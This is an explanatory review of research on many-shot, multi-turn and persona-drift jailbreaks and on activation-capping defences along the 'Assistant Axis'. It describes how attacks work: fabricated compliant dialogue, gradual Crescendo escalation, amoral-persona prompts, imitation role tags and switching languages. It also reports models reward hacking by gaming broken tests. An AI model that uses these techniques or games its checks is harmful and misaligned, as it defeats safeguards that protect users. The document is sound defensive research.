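# Defences inside language models against many-shot, multi-turn and persona-drift jailbreaks

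## How long contexts wear down refusal, and how a defence is measured

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce an answer its developers trained it to refuse. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude begin as models that predict the next fragment of a text. A second phase, post-training, teaches them to reply as a helpful assistant and to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. Researchers often test refusal with a single harmful question in an otherwise empty conversation, but real conversations run longer. Models can also take in longer texts than before. At the start of 2023, a context window, the amount of text a model can process at once, held about 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). By April 2024 some models accepted a million or more, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

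A model that refuses a bare request may comply with the same request at the end of a long prompt or conversation. The problem also occurs in ordinary use. In August 2025, after a California couple said that ChatGPT had assisted in their son's suicide, an OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes become less reliable in long interactions" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*).

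### Many-shot prompts, escalation and drifting personas

A many-shot jailbreak is one long prompt filled with invented exchanges, or shots, in which an assistant complies with a user's harmful requests. The attacker's real request comes last. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) scaled up earlier versions of the attack that used a handful of shots. On Claude 2.0, the attack failed completely with 5 shots and worked consistently with 256. On yes-or-no questions about traits such as psychopathy, about 128 shots were enough for the attack to work on all five models compared, including GPT-4.

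The likely cause is in-context learning, a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. A model shown a list of English words with their French translations will translate the next word. In the same way, a model shown a hundred compliant answers tends to give another one.

A multi-turn jailbreak reaches the harmful request through the real conversation, without needing invented dialogue. The standard test is Crescendo, which Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. Crescendo opens with a harmless question on a related subject and moves toward the goal in small steps, each building on the model's previous reply. Russinovich and colleagues compare it to the foot-in-the-door tactic, in which a person who has agreed to something small becomes more likely to agree to something larger. A filter that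 scores messages one at a time can catch little, since few of the messages look harmful alone.

In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal representation of a harmful reply when it saw only the last message of a Crescendo attack with its representation of the same reply when it also saw the earlier turns. With the full history, its representation of the reply was closer to those of harmless data than to those of harmful data. They suggest that the attack may work because at no turn does the conversation look enough like the cases on which the model learned to refuse.

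The third kind of erosion happens when the model takes on another character. A model that has learned from human writing can continue a text in almost any voice, and post-training only makes the assistant its default. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) harmful questions, first alone and then after an instruction to play a character inclined to comply. The models gave harmful answers 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the time without the instruction and 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time with it.

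A model can also drift gradually from its default character with no attacker present, which Lu and colleagues call persona drift. They simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The tested models stayed close to the assistant character when helping with coding and writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI and self-awareness. Lu and colleagues worry more about this drift than about deliberate drift, because it exposes people to harmful replies they never sought.

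### Directions, projections and steering

Several defences work on the model's internal state. A transformer, the design behind current language models, turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen 3 32B, 80 in Llama 3.3 70B). Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. The vector that each token carries from layer to layer is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer are called the activations.

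Researchers have found that some concepts correspond to directions in a model's activation space. To find the refusal direction, they usually average the model's activations over many harmful requests, subtract the average over many harmless ones, and scale the result to length one. They use this direction to read or induce refusal. The inner product of an activation with a direction, called its projection, measures how strongly the concept is present.

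Activation steering changes an activation along a chosen direction while the model runs, without changing the model's weights. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activation at some token is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The projection of the activation onto the direction is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction gives (4.2, 2.6), whose projection is 4.6, exactly 2 higher. The part of the activation at right angles to the direction does not change.

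Lu and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the model's persona. Their Assistant Axis points from the average of many role-played characters to the model's default assistant, so persona drift appears as a falling projection onto the axis. Their defence, activation capping, steers the model only when that projection drops below a set floor.

In one experiment, Qwen 3 32B and the other models answered an innocent question in one of 275 roles, then received a harmful question in the second turn. The first reply's projection on the assistant axis correlated moderately with the rate of harmful second replies (r between 0.39 and 0.52). First replies near the assistant end of the axis were very rarely followed by harmful ones. But an angel and a demon lie about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the assistant therefore makes harmful replies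 possible, but how often they occur depends largely on the character.

### The curve for shots

An attack curve plots attack success, or a stand-in for it, against the number of shots or turns. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that draw a harmful answer. It can stay at zero while the model's resistance is falling, so Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives it. An answer with probability one in a thousand has an NLL of 6.9 and a certain one has an NLL of 0, so a lower NLL on harmful answers means a weaker defence.

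Over a wide range of prompt lengths they found a power law. With n shots,

NLL(n) = C · n^(−a)

and, taking logarithms of both sides,

log NLL(n) = log C − a · log n.

On log-log axes, this is a straight line with intercept log C and slope −a. The intercept reflects how unlikely the harmful answer is before the examples accumulate, and the slope reflects how quickly adding examples makes it more likely.

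Suppose an attack starts to work once the NLL has fallen to some threshold T. Setting C · n^(−a) equal to T and solving for n gives the shots required:

n* = (C / T)^(1/a).

With a = 0.5 the exponent is 2, so doubling C multiplies the required shots by four. If T is 1 and C is 8, the attacker needs 64 shots, and a defence that doubles C to 16 raises the number to 256. This is a real gain against a fixed context window, but windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to a million, a factor of 250, which is enough to offset nearly four doublings of C.

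If a defence instead leaves C at 8 and halves the slope a to 0.25, the attacker needs 4,096 shots. At a = 0.1 the attacker needs more than a billion, and at a = 0 the attack fails because the NLL stays at 8 however many examples the prompt contains. Raising the intercept only increases the number of shots the attacker needs.

Anil and colleagues write the law with a constant, K, added on the right. If K is above zero, the line bends and levels out, so a defence could also succeed by raising K past the threshold. The fine-tuning they tried raised the intercept but left K and the slope roughly unchanged.

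There are other reasons to distrust a defence that only delays a jailbreak. When Anil and colleagues combined many-shot prompts with a second, unrelated jailbreak, harmful answers became more likely at every prompt length. A lower intercept reduces the number of shots an attack needs, just as a higher one increases it. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family also had steeper slopes than smaller ones. The slope is hard to change directly because harmless in-context learning follows the same kind of power law. A method that flattened every such curve would also remove the model's ability to learn tasks from examples, which users want.

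Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model than Claude 2.0. Measured success rates can be less regular than the law. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, saw them dip and rebound as prompts grew, and found that total length mattered more than the number of examples.

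Where does steering fit into this picture? Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model as if it held a degree of belief that it should act out a given persona. Each example in the prompt adds evidence for the persona, at a diminishing rate. Steering adds a fixed amount whatever the prompt contains. In symbols, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the persona is

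s·m + b + g·N^(1−d)

where m is the strength of the steering, b the starting odds, N the number of shots, and s, g and d constants fitted to the model's behaviour. The model flips to the persona when the sum crosses zero. Take g = 1 and d = 0.5. If the starting value b is −4 and there is no steering, the flip comes at 16 shots. Steering that subtracts another 4 moves it to 64. Constant steering, on this account, behaves like a higher intercept and postpones the flip.

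On yes-or-no persona questions with up to 128 shots, the formula's predictions for Llama 3.1 8B correlated with held-out results at 0.98, and its predicted flip points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The fit holds only for moderate steering strengths, and steering had no clear effect on at least one other small model. Yes-or-no questions about personality are also quite different from requests for weapon instructions. The current formula doesn't cover a floor such as activation capping, because the floor's push grows as the projection falls. Measurements are needed to determine whether such a floor flattens the curve or only moves it.

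### The curve for turns

For conversations, the horizontal axis is the turn number. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tracked safety over far more turns than the three to ten that most tests cover. They tested three open-weight models (Gemma-4-26B from Google, Llama-3.2-3B from Meta and GPT-OSS-20B from OpenAI) on two harmful prompts, one seeking specialised medical advice and the other concerning weapon construction. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the goal. A separate classifier, Llama Guard 4, labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

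They measure conversation length by depth, the number of messages from both speakers after the opening prompt, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. Up to depth 11, they explored every branch of a tree in which each speaker produced two alternative messages at every step. Each tree contained 2,048 complete conversations, and they built ten trees for each model and prompt. Such trees become unmanageable at greater depths, so for depth 101 they sampled 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and prompt, 50 for each of 50 random seeds.

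In one tree, grown with the Llama model from the medical prompt, the share of safe replies fell from near-complete at the opening to roughly 45 percent by depth 11. The averages over all seeds are similar:

| Model | Prompt | Safe at first reply | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
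| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Most of the loss in safety comes early, starting around depth 3 or 4, and the decline is slower for the rest of the conversation. The depth 1 figures come from only twenty replies, two from each of ten trees, so the difference between 85 and 100 percent there could be three replies. The study also used only two prompts and one automatic judge, and Salmani and Lewis present it as a proof of concept.

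In the long runs, they also found that the classifier rated more of the simulated user's messages safe as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. They read this as a sign that the accumulated history matters, particularly the assistant's own earlier concessions. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, found that a reply's position on the Assistant Axis depended mostly on the latest user message, though that message poorly predicted the change from the previous reply. The two results may be compatible, because one concerns position on an axis and the other harmful content, and a message that looks innocent to a classifier can still refer back to a harmful goal. But a defence that corrects each reply separately is more promising if Lu and colleagues' pattern also holds for harmful answers under attack.

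Salmani and Lewis measure the share of safe replies at each depth. Other researchers plot a survival curve, which shows the share of conversations with no failure so far. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), a study of a trained defence for models that handle images as well as text, plots one over ten turns and counts a failure at the first reply whose safety score drops below a threshold. If every reply had an independent 10 percent chance of being unsafe, the share of safe replies would stay at 90 percent while the survival curve fell to 53 percent by the sixth reply. A falling survival curve therefore doesn't prove that the model's resistance is eroding. But an attacker may want only one dangerous answer, and then survival is the measure that matters.

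Models can return to safe replies after an unsafe one, and only the reply-by-reply curve shows this. *TAF-MED* (2026), a test of three-turn conversations in which users say they intend to treat themselves, found 2,521 of 4,000 conversations unsafe at the second turn, and 495 of those safe again at the third. The first reply was also a poor guide to later safety, since 61.4 percent of conversations that began safely later turned unsafe. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini (25.8 percent against 33.8), but 96.2 percent of its conversations that began safely later turned unsafe, compared with 70.9 percent for GPT-5.4 Mini.

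Papers can run the same attack under different test conditions. *PsychoPass* (2026) runs Crescendo for at most eight turns, allows two backtracks, and counts a success when a judge's score first crosses 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. *MT-JailBench* (2026) uses a five-point judge and retries whenever the judge gives the lowest score. More turns, more retries or a laxer judge will raise the success rate, so before-and-after figures for a defence are comparable only when the turn limit, retry rules and judge stay the same.

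### What a defence has to show

Defences against accumulation act in one of three places. Some change activations while the model runs, by steering or by imposing a floor, as capping does. These require access to the model's internals and can be switched off again. Others change the weights through further training on examples of attacks paired with refusals, which changes the model for every user. The rest leave the model as it is and change the context, for instance by adding a warning or by removing genuine role tags from what users type, which is input sanitisation. Role tags mark which text comes from the system, the user or the assistant. Ackerman and Panickssery tried one defence of each type on the same model, and their evaluation is a good guide to what to report for any defence.

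They measured the entire curve, from 0 to 48 shots in steps of two, with 100 attacks at each step. A result at one length cannot distinguish a higher intercept from a flatter slope. Their model's context window is 8,192 tokens, so any conclusions about longer prompts are extrapolated from the fitted line.

They also tested attacks adapted to the defence. An attacker will write imitation tags if a system strips role tags, so their sanitisation tests used imitation tags. A defence tested only against the attacks its designers expected may fail against others. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that circuit breakers, a defence that retrains a model's representations of harmful content, did not carry over from single requests to Crescendo, whose replies the model represents differently.

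An evaluation has to report over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside the attack curve, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect curve. Ackerman and Panickssery tested refusal with 200 prompts that a model should refuse and 200 that sound alarming but are harmless. To measure capability, they used a standard conversation test and a puzzle that a model can solve only by inferring the rule from examples in the prompt. They included the puzzle because many-shot attacks are linked to in-context learning.

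Tests on long harmless conversations are the easiest to leave out, and accumulation defences are the most likely to fail them. Some of the messages that moved Lu and colleagues' models away from the assistant character asked for a particular writing voice or described a user's private grief. A defence that treats all such movement as an attack will become guarded with novelists and people in distress. Safety gains can hide this. OpenAI reported in 2026 that its safe-response performance in long single conversations had improved by 50 percent in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16 percent in cases where the danger was to others. Reports of such gains should also include how often the same model became guarded, forty turns in, with a user who was in no danger and posed none.

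## Capping activations along the Assistant Axis

Activation capping keeps a model's projection onto the Assistant Axis from falling below a set minimum. It needs no further training and does not change the user's text. Lu and colleagues, from Anthropic, the University of Oxford and the research training programme MATS, released the method in January 2026 and presented it that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference.

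The method depends heavily on the axis, because a floor along a badly chosen direction would hold the wrong thing in place.

### From 275 roles to one direction

Lu and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to draw up a list of 275 roles, from editors, consultants and gamers to oracles, ghosts and a hive mind, and to write five system prompts (instructions a model receives before a conversation) for each role. They also prepared 240 questions that different characters might answer differently, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work. Each role answered every question under each of its five prompts, giving 1,200 responses per role. For the default character, they collected another 1,200 responses by asking the same questions under four neutral instructions, such as "Respond as yourself", and once with no instruction.

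Models don't always adopt the role they are given. When Qwen 3 32B was told to be an accountant and asked whether it was a language model, it replied that it was one and not an accountant. If many replies like this were included, the average for accountants would mostly describe the assistant, so Lu and colleagues had a judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, sort the responses by how far the model had entered the role. In full role-play the model never mentions being an AI, while in partial role-play it still identifies as an AI but shows some of the character's attributes. They discarded responses with no role-play, including refusals, and kept a role only if it had at least ten full or ten partial responses.

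They then averaged the residual stream over all the tokens of the remaining responses, which gave a role vector for each role. The Assistant Axis is a subtraction, carried out separately at every layer:

axis = (mean activation of the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors for full role-play)

Suppose three roles have the activation vectors (1, 4), (3, 0) and (2, 2), and the default assistant is at (5, 2). The roles average to (2, 2), and subtracting that from the assistant's vector gives the axis, (3, 0). The roles differ a good deal on the second number, but averaging cancels those differences, so the axis reflects only how the assistant differs from the average role.

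A real axis captures everything that separates the assistant from the average character, including differences unrelated to safety. When Lu and colleagues compared Qwen's axis with vectors for 240 character traits, "transparent" and "grounded" lay toward the assistant end and "enigmatic", "subversive" and "dramatic" toward the other, though only one or two of these traits suggest danger.

Lu and colleagues found this axis with principal component analysis, which identifies the directions along which a set of points varies most. In all three models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B), the first principal component of the role vectors had evaluators, reviewers and consultants at one end, and bards, ghosts and other fantastical figures at the other. On a scale where 0 is the lowest role and 1 the highest, the default assistant was 0.03 from one end of this component, but between 0.27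 and 0.50 from the nearer end on the next nine. Roles fell in similar positions on the first component across models, with correlations above 0.92 between every pair. So the largest single difference between characters in these models is roughly how much they resemble the assistant.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The similarity between the first component and the subtraction was above 0.60 at every layer and above 0.71 at the middle layer. A similarity of 0.71 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, so the two directions are related but far from identical.

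Lu and colleagues recommend computing the axis by subtraction, because the first principal component may not mean the same thing in another model. In Llama 3.1 70B, a close relative of one of their three models, the default assistant didn't lie at either end of that component. They call the two directions equally effective in their main discussion, but in their capping comparison, a floor along the first component reduced harmful answers less than a floor along the subtraction direction in both Qwen and Llama. They ran that comparison on different software, which lowered benchmark scores by 2 to 3 percent, so its results are useful mainly for ranking settings.

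The Assistant Axis seems to exist before post-training. Lu and colleagues used the axes of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B to steer the base versions of those models, which had no post-training. When steered toward the assistant end, the base models completed "My job is to" more often with supportive professions, such as therapist or consultant, and less often with a religious or spiritual purpose. Post-training apparently draws on a family of helpful human characters that the model had already learned in pretraining, but they write that it "only loosely tethers" the model to that region. Setting a floor on activations along the axis is an attempt to keep the model closer to it.

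Lu and colleagues found that all the components of persona space together accounted for 19.4 to 33.6 percent of the variation in activations across 18,777 assistant responses from real chats. The rest probably reflects what the reply is about and how it is worded. That leaves some room to correct a reply's character without disturbing its content.

### Why not steer all the time?

Lu and colleagues first tried the simplest use of the axis, which is to add a multiple of it to a middle layer's activations at every token, whatever the model is doing. They tested this on 1,100 pairs of a role prompt and a question, drawn from an existing collection of persona jailbreaks covering 44 categories of harm. One prompt casts the model as an embittered tutor who helps students cheat, another as a notorious conspiracy theorist. DeepSeek-V3 judged whether each answer was harmful, and it agreed with a human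 rater on 91.6 percent of 200 samples.

Steering toward the assistant end significantly lowered the rate of harmful answers. Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. Most often the model stayed on the subject and gave a harmless answer. For example, when Llama 3.3 70B was playing an eco-extremist and was asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, it suggested property damage and cyberattacks. After steering, it suggested boycotts and reporting the businesses to regulators.

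Steering worked less well in some transcripts. When Qwen was cast as the head of a trafficking ring and asked how it chose victims, the steered model gave bland advice about recruiting job candidates. The advice is harmless, but nothing in it suggests the model recognised what it was asked. Gemma, cast as an activist who urges self-harm as protest, still wrote under steering that drastic measures are sometimes necessary before it pointed to sources of help.

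Anthropic writes in its summary of the research that it developed capping because constant steering, which applies even when no attack is under way, could reduce jailbreaks but risks hurting the model's capabilities. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examines the same risk in Contrastive Activation Addition, a common technique that adds a fixed vector representing some behaviour. Such a vector can change the intended behaviour and damage unrelated abilities at the same time, and both effects can vary sharply with the layer and the strength of the steering. A developer therefore has to search for a tolerable combination of layer and strength for each behaviour.

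### The capping rule

Capping replaces the constant push with a conditional one. At a chosen layer, it updates the activation h of each token as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis at that layer, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of the activation h onto it, and τ is the threshold. Suppose τ is 10. If the projection is 4, the minimum of 4 − 10 and 0 is −6. Subtracting −6v adds 6v, which raises the projection to 10. If the projection is 13, the minimum of 13 − 10 and 0 is 0, so nothing changes.

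In the earlier two-number example, the activation (3, 1) had a projection of 2.6 onto the direction (0.6, 0.8). A floor of 4 adds 1.4 times the direction, which gives (3.84, 2.12), with a projection of exactly 4. This works only if v has length one. The raw subtraction doesn't produce a vector of that length, so the implementer has to rescale it first. If v had length 2, the correction would raise the inner product by four times the missing amount.

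The table compares a floor of 10 with a constant push of 6, chosen so that both raise a projection of 4 to 10.

| Projection before | After adding 6 to every token | After a floor at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 19 | 13 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| −5 | 1 | 10 |

The constant push moves activations that were already assistant-like, and it doesn't move the one that has drifted furthest far enough. The floor leaves the first two rows unchanged and makes its largest correction in the last. This would be useful against an attack that works by accumulation. If each additional shot or turn lowered the projection a little more, the floor's correction would grow to match, while a constant push would eventually be too small.

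That argument covers only harm that shows up as a falling projection. Whatever made the demon more dangerous than the angel in Lu and colleagues' role experiment must lie in other directions, which the floor doesn't change. The floor also gives activations that started at 4 and at −5 the same projection, so at that layer the axis no longer separates being slightly in character from complete immersion. A later section discusses the problem this causes for fiction and role-play.

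The name "capping" causes some confusion because it suggests an upper limit, and Lu and colleagues do describe the method as clamping activations that exceed a normal range. But their formula sets a minimum, as they note, and would set an upper limit only if max replaced min. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) defines addition, cap and floor as three separate operations, and its floor is the rule given above. Whether the rule is a floor or a ceiling depends partly on which way the axis points. If it pointed from the assistant toward the role-played characters, every projection would change sign, and a floor at 10 would become a ceiling at −10.

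Lu and colleagues found that they had to cap several layers at once to see useful effects, probably because every layer adds to the residual stream, so later layers can undo a correction made at a single layer. Each capped layer has its own axis and threshold.

### Choosing the threshold and the layers

A floor that is too low hardly ever acts, while one that is too high steers the model constantly. To find the normal range, Lu and colleagues computed the projections of 912,000 responses, some from the default assistant and some from the models in character. The 275 roles account for 330,000 of these, and most of the rest come from a parallel set of prompts that encouraged or discouraged the 240 traits.

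They tried floors at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of this distribution. The 25th best balanced reducing harmful answers with preserving capabilities. It is also close to the average projection of the default assistant's responses, so in effect the floor stops the model's projection from falling below roughly the assistant's typical value.

The 25th percentile seems surprisingly low. The default assistant lies near one extreme of the roles, so its average projection ought to exceed most of those from models in character. The calibration set may contain many assistant-like responses, since half of the trait prompts discourage the trait in question, or the percentile may be counted down from the assistant end. Anyone reproducing the method would do better to check the threshold against the default assistant's average than to copy the 25th percentile.

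In their tests, Lu and colleagues applied the rule at every token. The tokens of an ordinary reply scatter around the average, so those that fall below a floor set at the typical value get a push even when nobody is attacking. Anthropic calls the intervention light-touch and says it leaves most behaviour untouched. For ordinary English replies the pushes are probably small, but they may not be rare.

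Lu and colleagues chose which layers to cap by testing blocks of adjacent layers at different depths. They tried blocks of 4, 8 and 16 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 8, 16 and 24 layers in Llama 3.3 70B. The best block was layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama. Both begin about 70 percent of the way through the model. They don't give a best setting for the third model, Gemma 2 27B, so the results that follow apply only to Qwen and Llama.

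### Results on persona jailbreaks and benchmarks

Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts from the same jailbreak collection. Undefended, the three models had given harmful answers to 65.3 to 88.5 percent of these prompts, and to 0.5 to 4.5 percent of the bare questions. For capabilities they used four benchmarks:

- IFEval, 541 problems that test whether a model follows instructions;
- MMLU Pro, a broad test of knowledge, from which they took 1,400 questions;
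- GSM8K, 1,000 mathematics word problems;
- EQ-Bench, 171 problems on emotional intelligence, which they included because they suspected that capping might weaken softer skills.

With the best settings, capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60 percent with no net loss on the benchmarks. A few settings raised some scores slightly. Anthropic reports a reduction of roughly 50 percent.

Both figures are relative to the undefended rate. For example, a 60 percent cut would reduce a rate of 65.3 percent to about 26 percent, and a rate of 88.5 percent to about 35 percent. A 50 percent cut would reduce them to about 33 and 44 percent. These two starting rates come from the range over all three models, so they need not be the rates for Qwen and Llama. The improvement is large, far more than errors by the judge could plausibly explain, but the capped model would still give harmful answers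 several times as often as an undefended model that is asked the question without a role prompt.

An attacker can also try again. If each attempt independently had a 26 percent chance of success, five attempts would produce at least one harmful answer about 78 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since a prompt that fails once will tend to fail again, but attackers can switch to a different character. A 26 percent success rate therefore slows down someone who needs a single dangerous answer, but doesn't reliably stop them. The reduction helps more with unplanned harm, where the user isn't trying to get around the defence.

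The reduction that Lu and colleagues report may overstate the effect, because they chose the best combination of threshold, width and depth by its scores on the same jailbreaks and benchmarks. Picking the best of many settings favours those that happened to do well on this sample, so the effect might be smaller on a fresh set of prompts. They also checked the chosen settings on a handful of longer conversations, but these were case studies and don't provide a second success rate.

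The other reason is that they added up the percentage changes on the four tests for each setting, so a 2 percent gain on mathematics would hide a 2 percent loss on emotional intelligence. The tests also consist mostly of bounded tasks, which Lu and colleagues had found keep a model near the assistant end, where the floor changes activations least. These benchmarks are therefore a weak test for side effects on fiction or on conversations about grief.

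Each of these attacks consists of one role prompt and one question, unlike many-shot and multi-turn jailbreaks. The whole test is therefore a single point at the far left of an attack curve, before anything has accumulated. It shows that a floor can resist a sudden change of character, but not whether the floor flattens the curve or merely starts it higher up. Lu and colleagues' evidence on longer exchanges comes from replayed conversations, which the next section covers.

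### Models the test left out

Gemma, Qwen and Llama are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many newer systems are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Lu and colleagues ran all three models without step-by-step reasoning, switching off Qwen's thinking mode, and they note that none is a frontier model. A reasoning model writes a long stretch of private text before its answer, and the persona could drift within that text. It is an open question where the assistant persona lies in such a model, and whether a floor calibrated on ordinary replies would suit its reasoning.

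There is some indirect evidence that capping still works during long reasoning. Meek and colleagues applied it to Qwen3.5-27B as the model worked on programming tasks, in runs of up to 120 turns that averaged about 80,000 tokens. They wanted to reduce reward hacking, in which a model games the tests of its work instead of doing the work. They deliberately broke the tests so a model could pass only by cheating. From 24 labelled training runs, they extracted a direction that separates reasoning about a cheat from reasoning that declines one. At layer 35, they capped the projection in the cheating direction, this time with a true upper limit. Reward hacking fell significantly, without a comparably large loss of coherence or capability.

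The result is encouraging for capping, and a single layer was enough in that case. But Meek and colleagues used capping to suppress a tendency to cheat, with no adversary trying to change the model's character. Their experiment didn't test the Assistant Axis or a jailbreak.

A company can cap activations in a model it runs on its own servers, but capping can't protect a model whose weights anyone can download, because a hostile user would run the model without the cap. Lu and colleagues describe putting the method into production as an open challenge.

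### Other languages

Lu and colleagues built and calibrated their axis in English. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, repeated the construction on Qwen 3 32B in 31 languages, using a smaller sample of 30 roles and 50 questions. The smaller sample changed the English axis little. Their English axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published one, and two of their own English runs had a similarity of 0.969 with each other.

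For the other 30 languages, similarity to the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. Two separate Swahili runs agreed with each other at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to account for much of Swahili's gap with English. Similarity rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that roughly indicates how much text in that language a model has seen. It averaged 0.846 for languages with more than 1 percent of the archive, 0.777 for those with between 0.1 and 1 percent, and 0.577 for the rest. Chinese was an exception, with a similarity of only 0.621, even though it is among the best represented languages and the company that makes Qwen is Chinese.

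To test whether the axis still works as a defence, Yoo and colleagues used a well-known jailbreak that tells the model to speak as AIM, an amoral chatbot that never refuses. They translated it into nine languages and placed it before 315 harmful requests in each. A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 3, and only a 3, meaning clear and useful help with the request, counted as harmful help. Across the nine languages, the rate of harmful help was 0.511 without steering, 0.229 with steering toward the assistant, and 0.577 with steering away from it.

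The drop is about 55 percent, close to what Lu and colleagues got from capping in English. However, Yoo and colleagues added a fixed vector at one layer to every activation, whatever its projection, so their result is evidence for the axis but not for the floor. The attack, the judge and the definition of harm also differed, so the similar percentages don't show that the two interventions are equally strong.

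At a low strength, steering along each language's own axis gave a rate of harmful help 1.8 percentage points lower than steering along the English axis. At higher strengths the difference was not statistically significant. So the English axis transfers well enough for strong steering, even though it points in a different direction from each language's own axis.

The English threshold transfers much less well. Yoo and colleagues did not run capping, but for layers 46 to 53 they projected each language's average default activation onto the English axis and compared the result with the English threshold, which capping would use as a floor. In every language except English, 30 in all, the default assistant was already below the threshold when answering an ordinary question with no role prompt and no attack.

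In those languages, capping would alter ordinary replies, as constant steering does. Suppose the English floor is 10 and the default assistant in some language averages 7. Capping would then raise the activations in ordinary replies by an average of about 3 or more, with the largest increases in the languages with the least training text. English benchmarks can't measure the effect on answer quality in Tamil or Javanese.

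Capping might help in low-resource languages. If a model's default state in such a language already lies nearer the role-playing end of the axis, a smaller shift is enough to take it into character. Yoo and colleagues consider this a possible reason why jailbreaks succeed more often in these languages. A floor that pulled the default back toward the assistant would then add protection where it is most needed, but the geometry can't tell us how much it would harm ordinary use. The measurements are also limited, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated all the prompts, no native speakers checked them, and the steering test used a single jailbreak on a single model.

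To fix this, Yoo and colleagues suggest calibrating the threshold separately for each language. That is straightforward when a conversation stays in one language. But users mix languages, and an attacker can switch on purpose, so a service with separate thresholds would need a rule for choosing between them when, for example, a Swahili request comes at the end of an English conversation.

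## What capping does over a long conversation

Activation capping cut harmful answers by nearly 60 percent when Lu and colleagues tested it on single questions. The same cut at every turn of a long conversation would lower the rate of harmful answers but not stop it from rising. For example, if an undefended model's rate rose steadily from 2 percent at the first turn to 30 percent at turn 15, a 60 percent cut at each turn would leave it rising from 0.8 percent to 12 percent. To keep the rate constant, capping would have to remove a growing share of harmful answers as the conversation goes on.

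A floor might do this, because its correction grows as the projection falls. Whether it does depends on how the projection changes during a conversation and how much of the harm comes from that fall.

### Drift over fifteen turns

For the simulated conversations in their drift experiment, Lu and colleagues wrote five user profiles for each subject (coding, writing, therapy-like talk and the philosophy of AI). One profile was a Berkeley student who wanted help with problem sets, and another was a graduate student who wrote late at night when their therapist wasn't available. The language model Kimi K2 generated 20 topics per profile, and the tested model received no system prompt. They repeated the experiment with three models playing the user (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) so that the result wouldn't depend on just one.

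At each turn, the researchers averaged the activations of all the replies on a subject and projected the average onto the Assistant Axis. In all three tested models, coding and writing conversations stayed fairly steady, while conversations on the other two subjects drifted. This held whichever model played the user, though with some differences. Gemma 2 27B also drifted in some writing conversations, probably because the user asked for a particular creative voice. Llama 3.3 70B drifted most in philosophical conversations.

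The later parts of these curves are based on fewer conversations, since the simulated user could end a conversation early. Lu and colleagues kept only the turns that at least ten conversations reached. They may also have exaggerated the drift by telling the model playing the user that its purpose was to evoke "interesting persona behavior" in the other model, which few real users set out to do.

Drift in a conversation may also come partly from the simulated user's own tendencies. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate controversial topics for 20 turns and tracked the text of their replies. Each model settled into a characteristic style when debating a copy of itself. In mixed pairs, the models moved toward each other's styles, but not equally. Claude Haiku had a strong influence on its partners, while GPT-4.1 nano shifted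 easily. Because results agreed across three simulated users, the simulated user's influence is less of a concern for the ranking of subjects than for the exact size of the drift.

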